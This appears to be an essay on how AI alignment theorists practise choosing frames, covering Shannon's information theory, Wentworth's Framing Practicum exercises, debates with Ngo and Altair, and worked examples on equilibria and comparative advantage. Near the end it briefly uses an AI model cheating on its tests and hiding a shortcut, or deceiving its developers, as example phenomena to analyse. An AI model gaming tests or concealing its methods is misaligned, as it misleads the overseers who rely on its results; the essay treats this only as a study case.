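# Practising how to frame a problem: exercises for AI alignment theorists

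## What a frame is and why alignment theorists practise finding one

A frame is a way of modelling a situation that determines what to pay attention to and which questions to ask. Scientists in established fields mostly inherit their frames. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, often have no agreed model of what they study, so their choice of which model to try first matters a lot. Since 2021, some of them have written exercises for practising that choice. The best known are in the Framing Practicum series on LessWrong, a forum where much alignment theory first appears.

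### Shannon and the telephone engineers

A useful example of a frame is information theory, which Claude Shannon, a mathematician and engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published in 1948. Until then engineers had mostly treated what a line carried and how it carried it as a single design problem: the voltage on a telephone wire rose and fell with the speaker's voice. Shannon measured both in the same unit, the bit. A source of messages produces a certain number of bits per second. A channel, such as a wire or a radio link, can carry a certain number, its capacity. Below that capacity a suitable code makes errors as rare as one likes, whatever the messages are about. For a source with two possible outcomes, of probability p and q, the information in each outcome is on average

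H = −p log₂ p − q log₂ q.

A fair coin gives one bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time gives about 0.9, because its tosses are easier to guess.

In *Shared Frames Are Capital Investments in Coordination*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asks how Shannon's information theory was useful to a telephone company. It offered a way to divide the work, though it did not at first let anyone run more calls through the same wires, since practical compression methods came later. Cable designers could aim for as many bits per second as possible without thinking about human speech, while encoder designers worked on fitting speech into few bits without thinking about the cable. Wentworth imagines two teams before Shannon who lack this division and have to deal with crosstalk, the leaking of one conversation into another. The cable team wants raw bandwidth and leaves crosstalk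 to the encoder, while the encoder team wants a cable built for crosstalk-free calls. Although they seem to be talking past each other, they disagree about one factual question, which is whether clever encoding can make up for a cable designed without regard to crosstalk.

The practical value of Shannon's theory was slower to arrive than Wentworth suggests. According to Guizzo (2003), in *The Essential Message*, veteran engineers hardly welcomed the theory, and some of Shannon's own colleagues found it interesting but not very useful. Aftab, Cheung and colleagues, in *Information Theory and the Digital Age*, describe the early research as mainly theoretical. They also note that the 1948 paper did contain a compression code, though not always the best possible one; David Huffman, then a student at MIT, found an optimal code three years later.

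The claim that engineers changed what they looked for is easier to defend. The usual remedies for noise were to raise the power or repeat the message. Guizzo gives an example with four letters, each written as two bits. Sending each letter three times takes six bits, and the letter can still be recovered if one bit flips. The five-bit codewords 00000, 00111, 11100 and 11011 give the same protection and raise the share of useful bits from 33 to 40 percent. Someone who thinks of noise as something to overpower has no reason to look for those codewords. Robert Fano, an early information theorist at MIT, told Aftab and colleagues that people developed very complicated codes because they knew from Shannon's theorem that it could be done.

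### Hypotheses, metaphors and framing effects

A hypothesis is a claim that evidence can support or refute, such as "this cable can carry a million bits per second". The frame is the prior decision to describe cables by their bits per second. Frames still involve factual commitments, and Wentworth insists that they can be wrong. On this account, a frame is correct when its approximations are accurate, what it leaves out is small and what it keeps in is large. Its usefulness is separate from its correctness and comes mostly from the questions it raises and the ways it offers to split a problem into parts.

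Wentworth illustrates both with a sled. Early experimenters find that they can predict a sled's speed once they fix its weight, the material of its underside, the material of the hill and the angle of the slope. Nothing else makes much difference, so they know what to measure and can study the sled apart from everything else. But if the real job is to get ore down a mountain, an engineer with this frame may design for speed and forget to ask whether the sled will hold together.

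Metaphors are one way to convey a frame. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp (2019), in *Perspectives and Frames in Pursuit of Ultimate Understanding*, uses "frame" more narrowly than Wentworth does. Camp distinguishes it from a "perspective", which is an open-ended disposition to notice certain features of things, explain them in certain ways and respond accordingly. A frame is whatever expresses a perspective in compact form, such as a slogan, diagram or cartoon. Metaphors do this, but so do literal truths, as when a speaker makes a point of mentioning that Barack Obama's middle name is Hussein. Wentworth's "frame" is closer to Camp's "perspective".

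Camp also makes "what to attend to" more exact by distinguishing prominent features from central ones. A prominent feature is one that people notice early and recall quickly, while a central feature is one they couldn't drop without changing much of their thinking about the subject. A new frame can change both which features are prominent and which are central, and it can also direct a search. Camp cites the historian Evelyn Fox Keller on the early twentieth-century idea of genes as a "code", which helped researchers partly because it was still vague enough to leave many possible mappings open. But a frame's intuitive appeal can also make people overlook whatever does not fit it.

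Camp observes that a person can agree with a perspective without being able to think with it. A student may accept that Feynman diagrams, the physicist's pictures of particle interactions, are the right way to see a problem and still see nothing in them at first. The new way of seeing may come suddenly or slowly. Camp is not writing about training, but if this is right, reading a definition of a frame will often not be enough, and working through cases is at least a sensible thing to try.

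Survey psychologists use "framing" in a different sense. Their "framing effect" is the change in people's answers when the same facts are presented in different words or a different order. For example, an operation sounds better with a 90 percent survival rate than with a 10 percent death rate. Camp takes such experiments as evidence that intuitive thinking shifts with context, often without anyone noticing. Unlike a survey respondent, a theorist tries a frame deliberately and hopes it will raise different questions to investigate.

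### Whether a frame can be true

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, uses the term more broadly. In *Meta-rationality and frames* (2023), Ngo defines a frame, "very roughly", as a cluster of concepts, beliefs, habits, values and other mental items that tend to be active together. Darwinism, deep learning, stoicism, patriotism and the rule of moving as fast as possible all count. Much of that list has little to do with modelling an AI system, but the argument Ngo builds on this definition also applies to the narrower sense.

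Ngo's *Frames in context* (2023) argues that probabilities don't apply to frames as they do to rival hypotheses. In Bayesian reasoning, one divides a total probability of one among a set of hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, and updates the division as evidence comes in. Ngo thinks frames don't fit this scheme, partly because they are not simply true or false. Darwin's original theory had gaps and mistakes but was still much better than any other in its domain, so a single verdict on the whole theory would be pointless. Frames also overlap. A physics frame and a biology frame may both be mostly right but clash in a few places, so it would be odd to give physics a 60 percent chance and biology the other 40. Ngo's tentative example of such a clash is weight loss, where the physics frame supports "calories in = calories out", which may be a poor model in most practical circumstances.

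Frames also can't always be ranked on a single scale. Ngo imagines an economist and an environmentalist arguing about climate change. The economist predicts the specific consequences of many policies quite well. The environmentalist makes a few large predictions, for instance that the proposed measures will not keep atmospheric carbon dioxide below 450 parts per million, and considers most of the economist's numbers irrelevant. Each probably has some good points and some big oversights.

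Jan Kulveit replied that predictive processing, a theory from neuroscience, already describes all this under another name. In this theory, the brain holds layers of generative models that constantly predict incoming signals and adjust to reduce the error. These models are better or worse rather than true or false, and they overlap. For example, a model of microeconomics and a model of Buddhist philosophy probably share some parts that deal with human desire. Ngo agreed that the ideas were similar but didn't accept that they were the same. Predictive processing treats a plan of action as a prediction about oneself, and Ngo thought this failed for explicit reasoning. If someone stranded in a desert without food held a fixed belief that they would not be hungry in ten hours, they should infer that rescue is coming, but nobody does this. Ngo thought it would be simpler to call the "belief" a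 goal. Kulveit agreed that the theory applies more directly to low-level processing than to deliberate thought, and Ngo remained fairly uncertain.

Wentworth's objection came a year later, in a comment on Ngo's *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024). Ngo had argued that people should reason with whole models, which can be nearer to or further from the truth. "The Earth is a sphere" is mostly true, and all points on a sphere's surface are exactly the same distance from its centre. But concluding that all points on the Earth's surface are the same distance from its centre would mean denying that mountains exist. Wentworth agreed about reasoning with large models but rejected the rest, arguing that a Bayesian already evaluates every statement inside a model, which can include uncertainty about what a speaker means as another variable. Wentworth thought that Ngo had found real problems but that degrees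 of truth did nothing to solve them.

Who is right about the formalism matters little for someone doing exercises. Ngo's opponents do not dispute that useful models can overlap, and the criteria in Wentworth's own test of correctness, "accurate" and "small", are matters of degree. So finding a second frame that fits a problem is no evidence against the first.

### A field that lacks a shared frame

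Wentworth calls alignment "preparadigmatic". The word goes back to the historian of science Thomas Kuhn and describes a field whose researchers do not yet share problems, methods and standards of success. Kuhn's example is optics before Newton, when each writer had to rebuild the subject from its foundations, chose supporting experiments more or less freely, and often wrote as much to answer rival schools as to explain nature. Wentworth sees the same thing in alignment, where a research agenda is at least as much a defence of its framing as it is technical work.

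A mistaken agreement can be worse than none. If the telephone engineers wrongly agree to ignore crosstalk, they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a useless cable. Without an agreement, they would at least know not to build it yet.

The description fits some parts of alignment better than others. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve, though others, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, fear there is too little time. People who work in Leike's way have existing systems to study and results to argue over. Researchers need a frame more in agent foundations, the branch that looks for a mathematical theory of what an agent is, where people disagree even about what kind of inquiry they should pursue.

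In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) wrote that the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Its subject is a real phenomenon, so elegant theorems are not enough. Its methods are almost entirely mathematical, and Altair found it hard even to think of an experiment that would help, because the powerful agents in question did not exist and the models of the time did not display the phenomenon. Altair compared the field to computability theory, which people worked out largely on paper before they had general-purpose computers. Altair also admitted that the field was still working out which mathematical objects to study, which is a framing problem.

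The post drew two dozen comments, which reached no consensus. An anonymous critic answered that a theorist who runs no experiments cannot discover that a theory is wrong for the job, and that humans and current AI models are both available for testing. The critic added that computation may be a rare intuitive idea that happens to formalise well. A commenter called aysja countered that Einstein's thought experiments, Galileo's concepts and Turing machines all came from first-principles thinking. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded only after scientists had checked them against observation. Nate Showell compared the field to string theory. Altair replied that "experiments" had not meant all contact with reality, that the aim was a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and that after about three years there was not yet a theory to test.

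Other commenters addressed the comparison with computability. Altair had said that Turing wanted to understand computation in order to build better computers, but they pointed out that his theory answered a problem in pure mathematics and that the practical work came afterwards. This complicates the comparison, because reasoning on paper did produce the right concept, but Turing hadn't set out to find it for a practical purpose. Mateusz Bagiński suggested that agents might turn out to resemble complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to simulate or observe the rest.

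*Agent Foundations: Paradigmatizing in Math and Science* (2025), a response to Altair, treats making a paradigm as the work itself and thought experiments as the way to find good definitions. Altair had been less sure that the idea applies. In a dialogue about chaos theory, Altair and Elizabeth discuss what a paradigm would be in a field closer to mathematics than to science. The critic's worry applies either way, since a theorist who picks the wrong objects may prove true theorems about them for years without finding any sign of the mistake in the theorems.

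### Three abilities

"Finding a frame" can mean three things. One is recognising where a known frame applies. After 1948, an engineer working on a satellite link could ask for its capacity in bits per second without inventing anything. The engineer only had to remember the idea of capacity and notice that it applied to the link.

Comparing several frames on one problem takes a different skill. Wentworth's cable and encoder teams each have a workable view of crosstalk, but they lack someone who can understand both views and identify the fact on which they differ.

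A theorist can also invent a frame nobody has, as Shannon did, but even the inventor may be a poor guide to how it is done. Guizzo describes an evening in 1982 when the engineer Bob Price asked Shannon whether certain diagrams in the theory had come out of wartime work on cryptography. "Well, I have no idea," Shannon said. Wentworth offers some advice on designing frames but knows of no systematic study of how it is done. In 2023, Ngo left constructing new frames to a planned later post.

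"Frame generation", the deliberate production of candidate frames for a problem, covers both recalling an old frame and constructing a new one, so the term partly obscures the difference between them. We don't know which of the two agent foundations needs. If the right mathematical object for describing agents already exists in another field, a theorist only has to recognise it. Otherwise, someone will have to construct one, as Shannon did, and a person who has learned to spot channels quickly in unlikely places has not yet shown any ability to do that.

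## Practising one frame on many cases

Wentworth designed the series *Framing Practicum* to train people to recognise where a known frame applies. In each of its eleven exercises, the solver takes one idea, such as stable equilibrium, and looks for it in places where they have never seen it. Wentworth divides the use of a frame into a trigger and an action. The trigger is noticing that the frame may apply, which Wentworth considers the hard part. The action is asking the questions that the frame suggests.

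### Why noticing comes first

Wentworth had explained the aim a few months earlier in *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* (2021). People basically understand how to build bridges or treat infections, meaning that enough money and labour will usually do it. They don't understand fusion power, cancer or neural networks this well, because the known methods fail. Wentworth argues that someone can specialise in such problems across fields by learning techniques that carry over from one to another.

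The card game Proset is Wentworth's example of how this works. Each card has dots of various colours, and the player looks for a set of cards on which every colour appears an even number of times. Trying combinations one by one is slow. But a player can also write each card as a column of ones and zeros, with a row for each colour, and look for columns that add up to zero when 1 + 1 counts as 0. Suppose that one card has red and blue dots, another blue and green, and another red and green. Then

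(1, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 1) + (1, 0, 1) = (2, 2, 2) → (0, 0, 0),

so these cards win. Row reduction, a routine method from linear algebra, finds a winning set in any deal that has one. Linear algebra also guarantees that there is one whenever there are more cards than colours.

Most people who have taken a linear algebra course can do row reduction. Noticing that it can solve a game about coloured dots is harder, and courses give little practice in that. Wentworth got the practice by keeping ten or twenty unsolved problems in mind, including ageing, time travel and making a real flying broomstick, and trying each new technique on them. After studying linear algebra, for example, Wentworth tried it on financial markets and on factoring large integers.

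The same post suggests an early form of the Framing Practicum, an exercise in which the reader finds an application of an idea "qualitatively different from anything you've seen before". When a reader asked how deeply to study each subject, Wentworth recommended learning enough to recognise reliably when it applies and leaving the rest until it is needed. Recognition has to come first because people look up a technique only when they suspect it is relevant.

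Wentworth had little evidence that exercises would help, and had never used them much outside coursework. These exercises imitated what Wentworth had done in the course of working on hard problems. Wentworth thought they would probably build the same skills faster, but nobody had tested this.

Commenters raised two doubts about the aim itself. One noticed that Wentworth's two lists also separate problems with cheap experiments from problems with expensive or unethical ones. If fusion is hard mainly because a realistic test costs billions of dollars, getting better at recognising frames won't help much. Another commenter, adamShimi, pointed out that Proset is already a well-defined problem, whereas the pioneers of computer science had to ask what a computation was. Recognising known techniques seems less useful for that. Wentworth agreed that formulating problems is a valuable skill, but expected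 people to learn it by working on many problems they don't understand.

### One exercise from start to finish

The exercise on stable equilibrium begins with a marble in a round bowl. The marble rolls around for a while and settles at the bottom. If someone pokes it, it rolls around and settles there again.

One reason to think of the marble is that a system goes back to normal after a disturbance. Another is that it stays suspiciously constant despite a lot of short-term noise.

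Anyone who wants to know where the marble will end up can ignore small pokes and look for things that move its resting place, such as tilting the bowl, bending it, or charging the marble with static electricity and holding another charge nearby. A very large push is a separate case because it can knock the marble out of the bowl.

The solver now has to find three stable equilibria unlike any they have seen before, and preferably name a few disturbances from which each would recover. This trains them to notice when the frame applies. Someone who has met equilibrium only in physics lessons may have learned to associate it with springs, and unfamiliar cases help them recognise the pattern elsewhere.

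The bonus exercise trains the action. For each of the three examples, the solver imagines wanting to change the equilibrium or explain why it changed, then works out which factors matter and which they can ignore. The whole exercise should take 15 to 30 minutes.

Nearly all the other exercises have the same structure. In the timescale separation exercise, solvers go back to equilibria from earlier exercises and practise only the action, which takes about 15 minutes.

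### Why wrong answers count

To count, an answer needs at least three examples that are new to the solver, but they don't have to be useful or even correct. Wentworth adapted these rules from the Babble Challenges, a LessWrong series that ran for several weeks and had participants list fifty ideas for a problem, however silly. To "babble" is to produce ideas without judging them. The premise is that people "prune", or throw out bad ideas, too early and so never get past their first few.

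Solvers post their answers behind spoiler tags so others can try the exercise first. Wentworth promised to upvote complete answers by default, even partly wrong ones, and to delete unkind comments even if they were valuable. Commenters were supposed to build on promising ideas instead of attacking weak ones. Wentworth reasoned that posting wrong things on the internet is frightening but a very fast way to learn, so the rules should make it less frightening.

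When an exercise counts ideas, solvers can pad their lists with variations on a single idea. *The Trouble With Babbles* illustrates this with four ways of getting a golf ball to the moon that are roughly one idea: carrying it there by jumping with rocket boots, or by jumping from a high platform, a high ladder or the top of a human pyramid. The organiser of the Babble Challenges had the same problem and refused to count a list that went through letters to China, to Russia and to NASA. Wentworth's version makes padding less tempting because it requires only three examples, each unlike anything the solver has seen. But nobody else can check what is new to the solver, so the rule depends on the solver's honesty.

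### The eleven frames

| Frame | What the solver looks for | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Stable equilibrium | A system that returns to the same state | What would move that state? |
| Bistability | A system that settles into one of two states | How large a push would switch it? |
| Dynamic equilibrium | Moving parts with a steady total or distribution | How fast do parts enter and leave each state? |
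| Timescale separation | A process much faster or slower than the one of interest | Can one treat it as finished, or as standing still? |
| Turnover time | Parts that change or get replaced more or less independently | How long does a typical part last? |
| Incentive | Someone who gets more of what they want for certain actions | Which unintended actions also pay? |
| Selection incentive | Things that survive, or that people choose, by some criterion | What does the criterion favour, whatever anyone intends? |
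| Comparative advantage | Several goals, and parts that one can adjust separately | At what ratio can each part trade one goal for another? |
| Semistable equilibrium | A stopping point that is also a point of no return | How close is the system to it? |
| General factor | Many signs that tend to occur together | Could one underlying cause produce them all? |
| Dynamic programming | A decision in several stages | From each possible position, what is the best way to finish? |

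Wentworth posted the dynamic equilibrium exercise on 16 August 2021. The idea for the *Framing Practicum* series came from daily discussions with Aysajan, another LessWrong user, and other people soon began writing exercises in the same format. DirectedEvolution posted one on semistable equilibrium on 14 October 2021, and tailcalled posted one on the general factor on 14 February 2022.

Some neighbouring frames, such as incentives and selection incentives, are easy to mix up. India's government guarantees farmers a minimum price for certain crops that reach a quality threshold, and pays nothing extra for better quality. Some farmers respond by mixing small stones into a good harvest to increase its weight. The pricing rule is an incentive because the farmers want the money and act to get it. A selection incentive doesn't require anyone to respond. One solver's example was a sales team in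 which people who sell little soon leave. Even if everyone is sincere, those who remain will tend to be people who think too highly of the product.

### A push and a tilt, with numbers

The stable equilibrium exercise contains no equations, but an equation makes the difference between poking the marble and tilting the bowl exact. Let x be the state of a system and x* its resting state. The simplest assumption is that the system returns at a rate proportional to its distance from rest:

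dx/dt = −k(x − x*).

If a push moves the system to x₀, its state after a time t is

x(t) = x* + (x₀ − x*)e^(−kt).

The remaining distance halves every 0.69/k units of time, however large the push was.

A room loses heat to the outside, with k = 0.5 per hour, and a heater adds 7.5 degrees per hour. If it is 5 °C outside, heat gain and loss balance at 5 + 7.5/0.5 = 20 °C. Someone opens the door for a while and the temperature drops to 14 °C. After they close it, the 6-degree gap shrinks to 3.6 degrees in one hour, 2.2 in two and 0.3 in six, and by the next day it is practically gone.

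In this model, the resting temperature depends only on the weather, the heater and the insulation. If the outside temperature drops by 4 degrees and stays there, the room ends up 4 degrees colder too. Better insulation, with k = 0.3, raises the resting temperature to 30 °C and slows the recovery from any disturbance, so that the gap halves every 2.3 hours instead of every 1.4. Opening the door is a push if someone soon closes it, but a tilt if nobody ever does, because k then stays higher and the resting temperature falls.

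Timescale separation uses the same numbers. Someone estimating next winter's heating bill can assume the room is always at its resting temperature, because the temperature recovers within hours and the bill covers months. Someone who walks through the room in a minute can treat its temperature as fixed, whether or not it has settled.

Bistability needs an equation with two stable resting states. A simple one is

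dx/dt = x − x³,

where the rate of change is zero at −1, 0 and 1. At x = 0.1 the rate is 0.099, so the system moves upwards and eventually settles at 1. From −0.1 it moves down and settles at −1. Small pushes away from either state die out, as in the heated room, with k = 2. The state at 0 is more like a pencil standing on its point, since any deviation from it grows.

If someone pushes the system from 1 down to 0.2, it goes back to 1, but if they push it to −0.2, it goes to −1 and stays there. A brief push can therefore have a permanent effect, so a solver who has learned to ignore brief pushes has to start asking how large the push is. Computer memory relies on the same effect. A memory element stores a bit by resting at one of two voltages, and the higher the barrier between them, the more energy it takes to write the bit and the less likely noise is to flip it.

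A constant force can also make the system switch. Subtracting a constant c gives

dx/dt = x − x³ − c.

As c increases from zero, the upper resting state and the tipping point in the middle move towards each other until they meet at x ≈ 0.58, when c ≈ 0.385. If c increases any further, both disappear, and the system slides down to the lower state without a push.

When the two equilibria meet, the system moves towards the point from above but away from it below. This is a semistable equilibrium. DirectedEvolution introduces it with the car race in *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which two drivers speed towards a cliff and the first to jump out loses. The edge gives them a reason to stop, but a car that goes over it only speeds up. Wentworth objected that the exact case should basically never happen, because the slightest change in a parameter leaves either two equilibria or none. The equation above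 shows this, with two equilibria near x = 0.58 when c = 0.38 and none there when c = 0.39. DirectedEvolution replied that a system may approach the point so slowly, and be disturbed so rarely, that we often find it nearby.

Wentworth liked the exercise anyway, calling it "a good thing" to find the frame bizarre, and paid DirectedEvolution $40 for it. Wentworth said a better name and a cleaner formalisation would have earned $10 more. One of Wentworth's own answers was a business that takes years of investment to become profitable. Its founders may give up at any step before that, but once it makes money they keep investing. This is a recognisable point of no return, though it doesn't match the equation very well. It seems an exercise can produce worthwhile examples even when they don't fit its definition exactly.

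### A missed multiplication

Some systems keep a steady total while their parts come and go. Wentworth (2021), in *Framing Practicum*, describes a box of air in which about as many molecules enter the upper left quarter as leave it. When such flows balance, the number of parts in a state equals their rate of entry times the average time they stay. One solver applied this to Lake Constance, which holds 48 cubic kilometres of water and takes in about 370 cubic metres per second. Dividing the volume by the inflow gives an average stay of about four years.

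In one example from the comments on the dynamic equilibrium exercise, someone noticed the right frame but did not use it fully. DirectedEvolution offered cell turnover as an answer and cited a paper on it. The human body replaces about 330 billion cells a day, and about 215 billion of them, or 65 percent, are red blood cells. Wentworth was confused because red blood cells last for months and so should not dominate the total. DirectedEvolution then found a units mistake in an earlier comment and corrected the number of red cells in the body from 30 billion to almost 3 trillion. Wentworth said this made more sense.

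But if there were 3 trillion cells, with 215 billion entering and leaving each day, each cell would last only about two weeks on average. Red blood cells live for about 120 days. Multiplying 215 billion by 120 gives about 26 trillion, which is close to the usual estimate, so the corrected number of 3 trillion was still too small by a factor of eight or nine. Both people understood dynamic equilibrium well, and one had just written the exercise on it. They had the trigger, and the action would have taken one line of arithmetic. This is only one case, but it is a reason to do the bonus exercise.

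### Trading apples for bananas

The *Framing Practicum* exercise on comparative advantage starts with a numerical example. Fruit Co has orchards at Xenia and Yuma, and each can grow apples or bananas. To grow one more unit of apples, Xenia has to give up 0.5 units of bananas and Yuma has to give up 1. Each orchard can also switch from apples back to bananas at its own rate. Suppose Xenia grows one more unit of apples and Yuma grows one less.

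| | Apples | Bananas |
|---|---|---|
| Change at Xenia | +1 | −0.5 |
| Change at Yuma | −1 | +1 |
| Change for Fruit Co | 0 | +0.5 |

The company has as many apples as before and 0.5 more units of bananas. In general, if growing one more apple reduces the banana crop by a at one orchard and by b at the other, moving one apple's worth of production to the first orchard gains b − a bananas. It doesn't matter which orchard is more productive overall, so the swap would still increase output if Yuma had better soil for both fruits.

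The company can't gain this way if both orchards trade apples for bananas at the same ratio, because b − a is then zero, or if an orchard already grows only the fruit it should specialise in, because it has nothing left to convert. A commenter noticed that the second condition depends on the direction of the swap. An orchard that grows only apples can't grow more of them, but it can still replace some with bananas, so an orchard that grows only the wrong fruit has plenty to gain.

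With more fruits, there are more possible swaps. Adding a third site, Zion, and a third fruit, coconuts, gives these ratios of apples to bananas to coconuts:

- Xenia 1 : 0.5 : 3
- Yuma 1 : 1 : 2
- Zion 1 : 0.5 : 1

Xenia and Zion have nothing to gain by swapping apples and bananas, since their ratios are the same. But Xenia can give up one unit of apples for three of coconuts, and Zion can replace those apples by giving up one unit of coconuts, so the company gains two units of coconuts.

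Solvers look for cases with several goals and several parts that can be adjusted more or less separately. The parts don't need preferences of their own. A car designer, for example, wants low noise and low cost. If reducing noise costs less in the engine than in the air conditioner, the designer can allow a slightly louder air conditioner, spend part of the savings on a quieter engine, and end up with a car that is both quieter and cheaper. For the bonus exercise, solvers explain what the ratios mean in their own examples and how they might measure them.

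One solver applied the frame to a student and the same person later in life. The student can earn $15 an hour now and expects to earn twice that after graduating, so an hour of free time costs $15 now and $30 later. Moving an hour of work into the future gains $15, minus the interest on any money the student has to borrow. This is the same calculation as in the Fruit Co case, and the bonus question has a clear answer. The same solver's example of a friendly and an aggressive police officer is harder to use, because nobody knows how to measure a suspect's trust or fear. A biologist suggested that hares and ground squirrels specialise in different seasons, but also asked whether economic frames could predict anything new about cells or would only rename known mechanisms.

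Another commenter argued that Fruit Co was a bad example. If the company values each fruit at a fixed price, it doesn't need to compare orchards, since each one can grow whatever is worth most. The comparison becomes useful when an extra banana is worth less the more bananas the company already has, or when the company must deliver a fixed amount of each fruit. The exercise doesn't include these conditions among the signs, and a solver who looks only for "several goals" will find cases where the frame applies but adds little.

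### What solvers ran into

The stable equilibrium exercise drew 22 answers. Solvers suggested the number of open tabs in a browser, a dog's regular patrol for food, and the number of houses on fire in a city, which firefighters keep near zero. One solver looked for an example that didn't involve time and chose the direction of the road from Chicago to New Orleans, which bends east and west but always returns to heading south.

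Several people reported that familiar cases kept coming back. One found it "harder than expected not to recycle from known instances" and had to rule out physics and markets before the exercise felt like finding examples rather than remembering them. That person's answers were the free space on a whiteboard, the number of social events in a calendar and the total weight of things in a room. Someone pointed out in reply that the exercise gets harder the more a person has already used the concept. Experts may therefore need stricter limits than beginners, who can still learn from a familiar example such as a spring.

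Another solver began by choosing a subject, such as lunch, and trying to show that it was a stable equilibrium. This went badly because there was always another detail to consider. For example, the plate is empty after the meal, but someone will fill it again tomorrow. The exercise became much easier when the solver realised they could choose what to include in the system. If cooking and digestion are left out, lunch has a stable end state in which the food is gone. This framing is useful for a picnic, where people don't want leftovers to carry home. A restaurant owner has to include deliveries and cooking, so the food supply is a dynamic equilibrium. The solver advised starting with the simplest system that could be useful and adding details only when necessary.

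This freedom can also make a frame fit too easily. Two solvers considered planetary orbits. One counted them as stable because a planet still moves in an ellipse after a small push. The other had the same idea but then noticed that the push changes the orbit permanently. Both were right about the physics, but the planet doesn't return to its old ellipse the way the marble returns to its old position. The phrase "still in orbit" is broad enough to hide this difference. A solver can guard against this by deciding exactly what should return to its old value before imagining the push.

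The tolerance for mistakes had mixed results. One answer gave a heavy rock as an example of an equilibrium because its weight tends not to change. A reader replied that mud on the rock would eventually fall off, but a piece that broke off would not grow back. The reader then suggested a better example, a car, whose owner both cleans off dirt and replaces missing parts. The same answer said that the liver removes excess salt from the blood. The kidneys do this, but neither reply mentioned the mistake. It is harmless for practising the trigger, since salt levels are a good equilibrium either way, but in the bonus exercise someone who wanted to change the salt level would study the wrong organ.

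Attempts at the bonus exercise also showed what the frame doesn't explain. One solver observed that their productivity returned to the same level after both good and bad weeks, and concluded that working harder for a week was only a push. That follows from the frame. The solver then argued that the resting level depends on one's identity and that small lasting habits would change it. That may be right, but the frame provides no evidence for it. Sleep, a different job or a better desk could also change the resting level.

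Doing a related exercise sometimes changed a solver's mind about an earlier one. One solver had listed browser tabs and social contact as stable equilibria, but after reading about dynamic equilibrium decided that they fitted better there, since both involve things that constantly come and go. In the timescale exercise, another solver added cases where the frame didn't apply. For example, a chess move turns a continuous hand motion into a definite position on the board, but this happens because players ignore small differences in where a piece stands. No fast or slow process is involved, so timescale separation doesn't help explain it. None of the exercises require counterexamples like this, but they seem worth adding, because someone who collects only positive cases may learn to see the frame where it doesn't apply.

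Examples that don't work can also expose a gap in the exercise. The one on dynamic programming describes a drive from Miami to Boston. Working backwards from Boston, the driver finds the shortest remaining distance from each city on the way. From city F, it is 150 + 430 = 580 miles through G and 200 + 400 = 600 through H, so only the route through G matters from then on. One solver followed the instructions with three examples, getting a degree, building a fence and making a friend, and broke each into smaller and smaller steps. Someone replied that these examples showed a condition missing from the description: the smaller problems have to resemble the original one, so that the same method solves them all. Finding the shortest way from F is the same kind of problem as finding it from Miami, but cutting planks is a different kind of problem from designing a fence.

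### Setting up a session

Stable equilibrium is a good first concept for such a session because solvers can test for it by disturbing the system slightly and seeing whether it goes back. Comparative advantage takes longer to explain but leads to more definite questions. It helps if the solvers already know the concept from one field, so they can concentrate on applying it to others. They should rule out that field at the start, along with any other where the concept is common.

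Three examples fit into half an hour and leave time for the bonus exercise. A longer list may push people past their usual ideas. One Babble Challenge participant later produced 74 discussion topics in 30 minutes. But people writing a long list also tend to produce variations on a single idea, like the jumps to the moon. A group that wants more than three examples could require each one to come from a different field.

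People can do the exercise alone, in pairs or in public. Working alone avoids embarrassment, but nobody is there to point out what the solver missed, such as the kidneys. When answers are public, readers may correct them. A reader of the dynamic equilibrium exercise noticed that it had the direction of a flow backwards, and Wentworth fixed it. But the rule that comments should be kind and build on good ideas may discourage people from pointing out errors in the examples. A group can keep the rule while everyone is looking for examples and drop it for the bonus exercise.

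When to start pruning is an open question. The person with 74 topics found that the topics answered slightly the wrong question and had to go through them again, but thought that the freedom might have produced better ideas in the end. A solver of tailcalled's exercise on the general factor deliberately avoided pruning, because the instructions encouraged that. Not pruning is sensible when many answers would do and good ones are easy to tell from bad. It works less well for problems such as filling in an empty Sudoku grid. There are a huge number of solutions, but someone who writes down digits without checking them will soon get stuck.

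Finding examples of equilibrium is the easier kind of task, so solvers can find all three before weeding out any that don't fit. The bonus exercise is a natural time to do this. If a solver can't name anything that would move the resting state, or can't say what returns to it, they should replace the example or look for a frame that fits it better.

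## Turning several frames on one phenomenon

Someone doing the *Framing Practicum* exercises can pick another example when one doesn't fit the frame. But a researcher usually has only one case, such as an AI model that has begun to cheat on its tests, and has to try other frames on it instead.

The exercise on timescale separation comes closest to this, because solvers apply a new frame to examples they have already described with an old one. One solver went back to the food in a pantry, an earlier example of dynamic equilibrium. Over several months, food comes in and goes out, and the amount stays near some average. But someone deciding what to cook tonight treats what is on the shelf as fixed.

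The two views can give very different numbers. Suppose a household buys 250 grams of butter every Saturday morning and eats it at a steady rate. It has 125 grams on average, which is useful to know when choosing a fridge. By Friday morning it has only about 36 grams left, which matters more to someone who wants to bake a cake. Both descriptions are accurate, and the right one to use depends on the decision.

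Other answers show what can go wrong. One solver wrote that the winner in a competitive market tends to be the previous day's winner, because markets change slowly compared with a day. A reader asked what the "winner of a market" was. It could be the firm with the most sales, the highest profit or the fastest growth, and these may change at different speeds. The same solver, who had ruled out the chess move, also ruled out a jazz improvisation that follows a sequence of chords, but the sequence is a pattern that stays the same even though it includes movement.

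### The procedure in reverse

The exercise stops there, without having solvers compare the old frame with the new one. A procedure that includes this comparison can start by describing the phenomenon with as little theory as possible, for example, "The model more often used a shortcut without mentioning it." "The model learned to deceive its developers" already includes a frame, since it implies that the model has some idea of what the developers believe. Solvers can test a description by checking whether people who disagree about the explanation would all accept it.

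The next step is to list frames to try, and the eleven from the practicum are a reasonable start. In *MATS Models*, an account of exercises for people entering alignment research, Wentworth (2022) suggests a few more, including arithmetic addition, information channels, optimisation, competition and agents. Researchers can also make their own list. Wentworth has participants write down everything they can think of about the systems that selection processes, such as natural selection or the training of a neural network, tend to produce. They work fast, leave mistakes in and don't yet try to connect the notes to a solution. The notes supply ideas for later exercises, and many of them can serve as frames.

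For each frame that seems at all promising, the researcher writes down five things:

- what is inside the system and what is outside it
- which variables to measure
- what one may ignore
- which question to ask next
- one prediction that could turn out to be wrong

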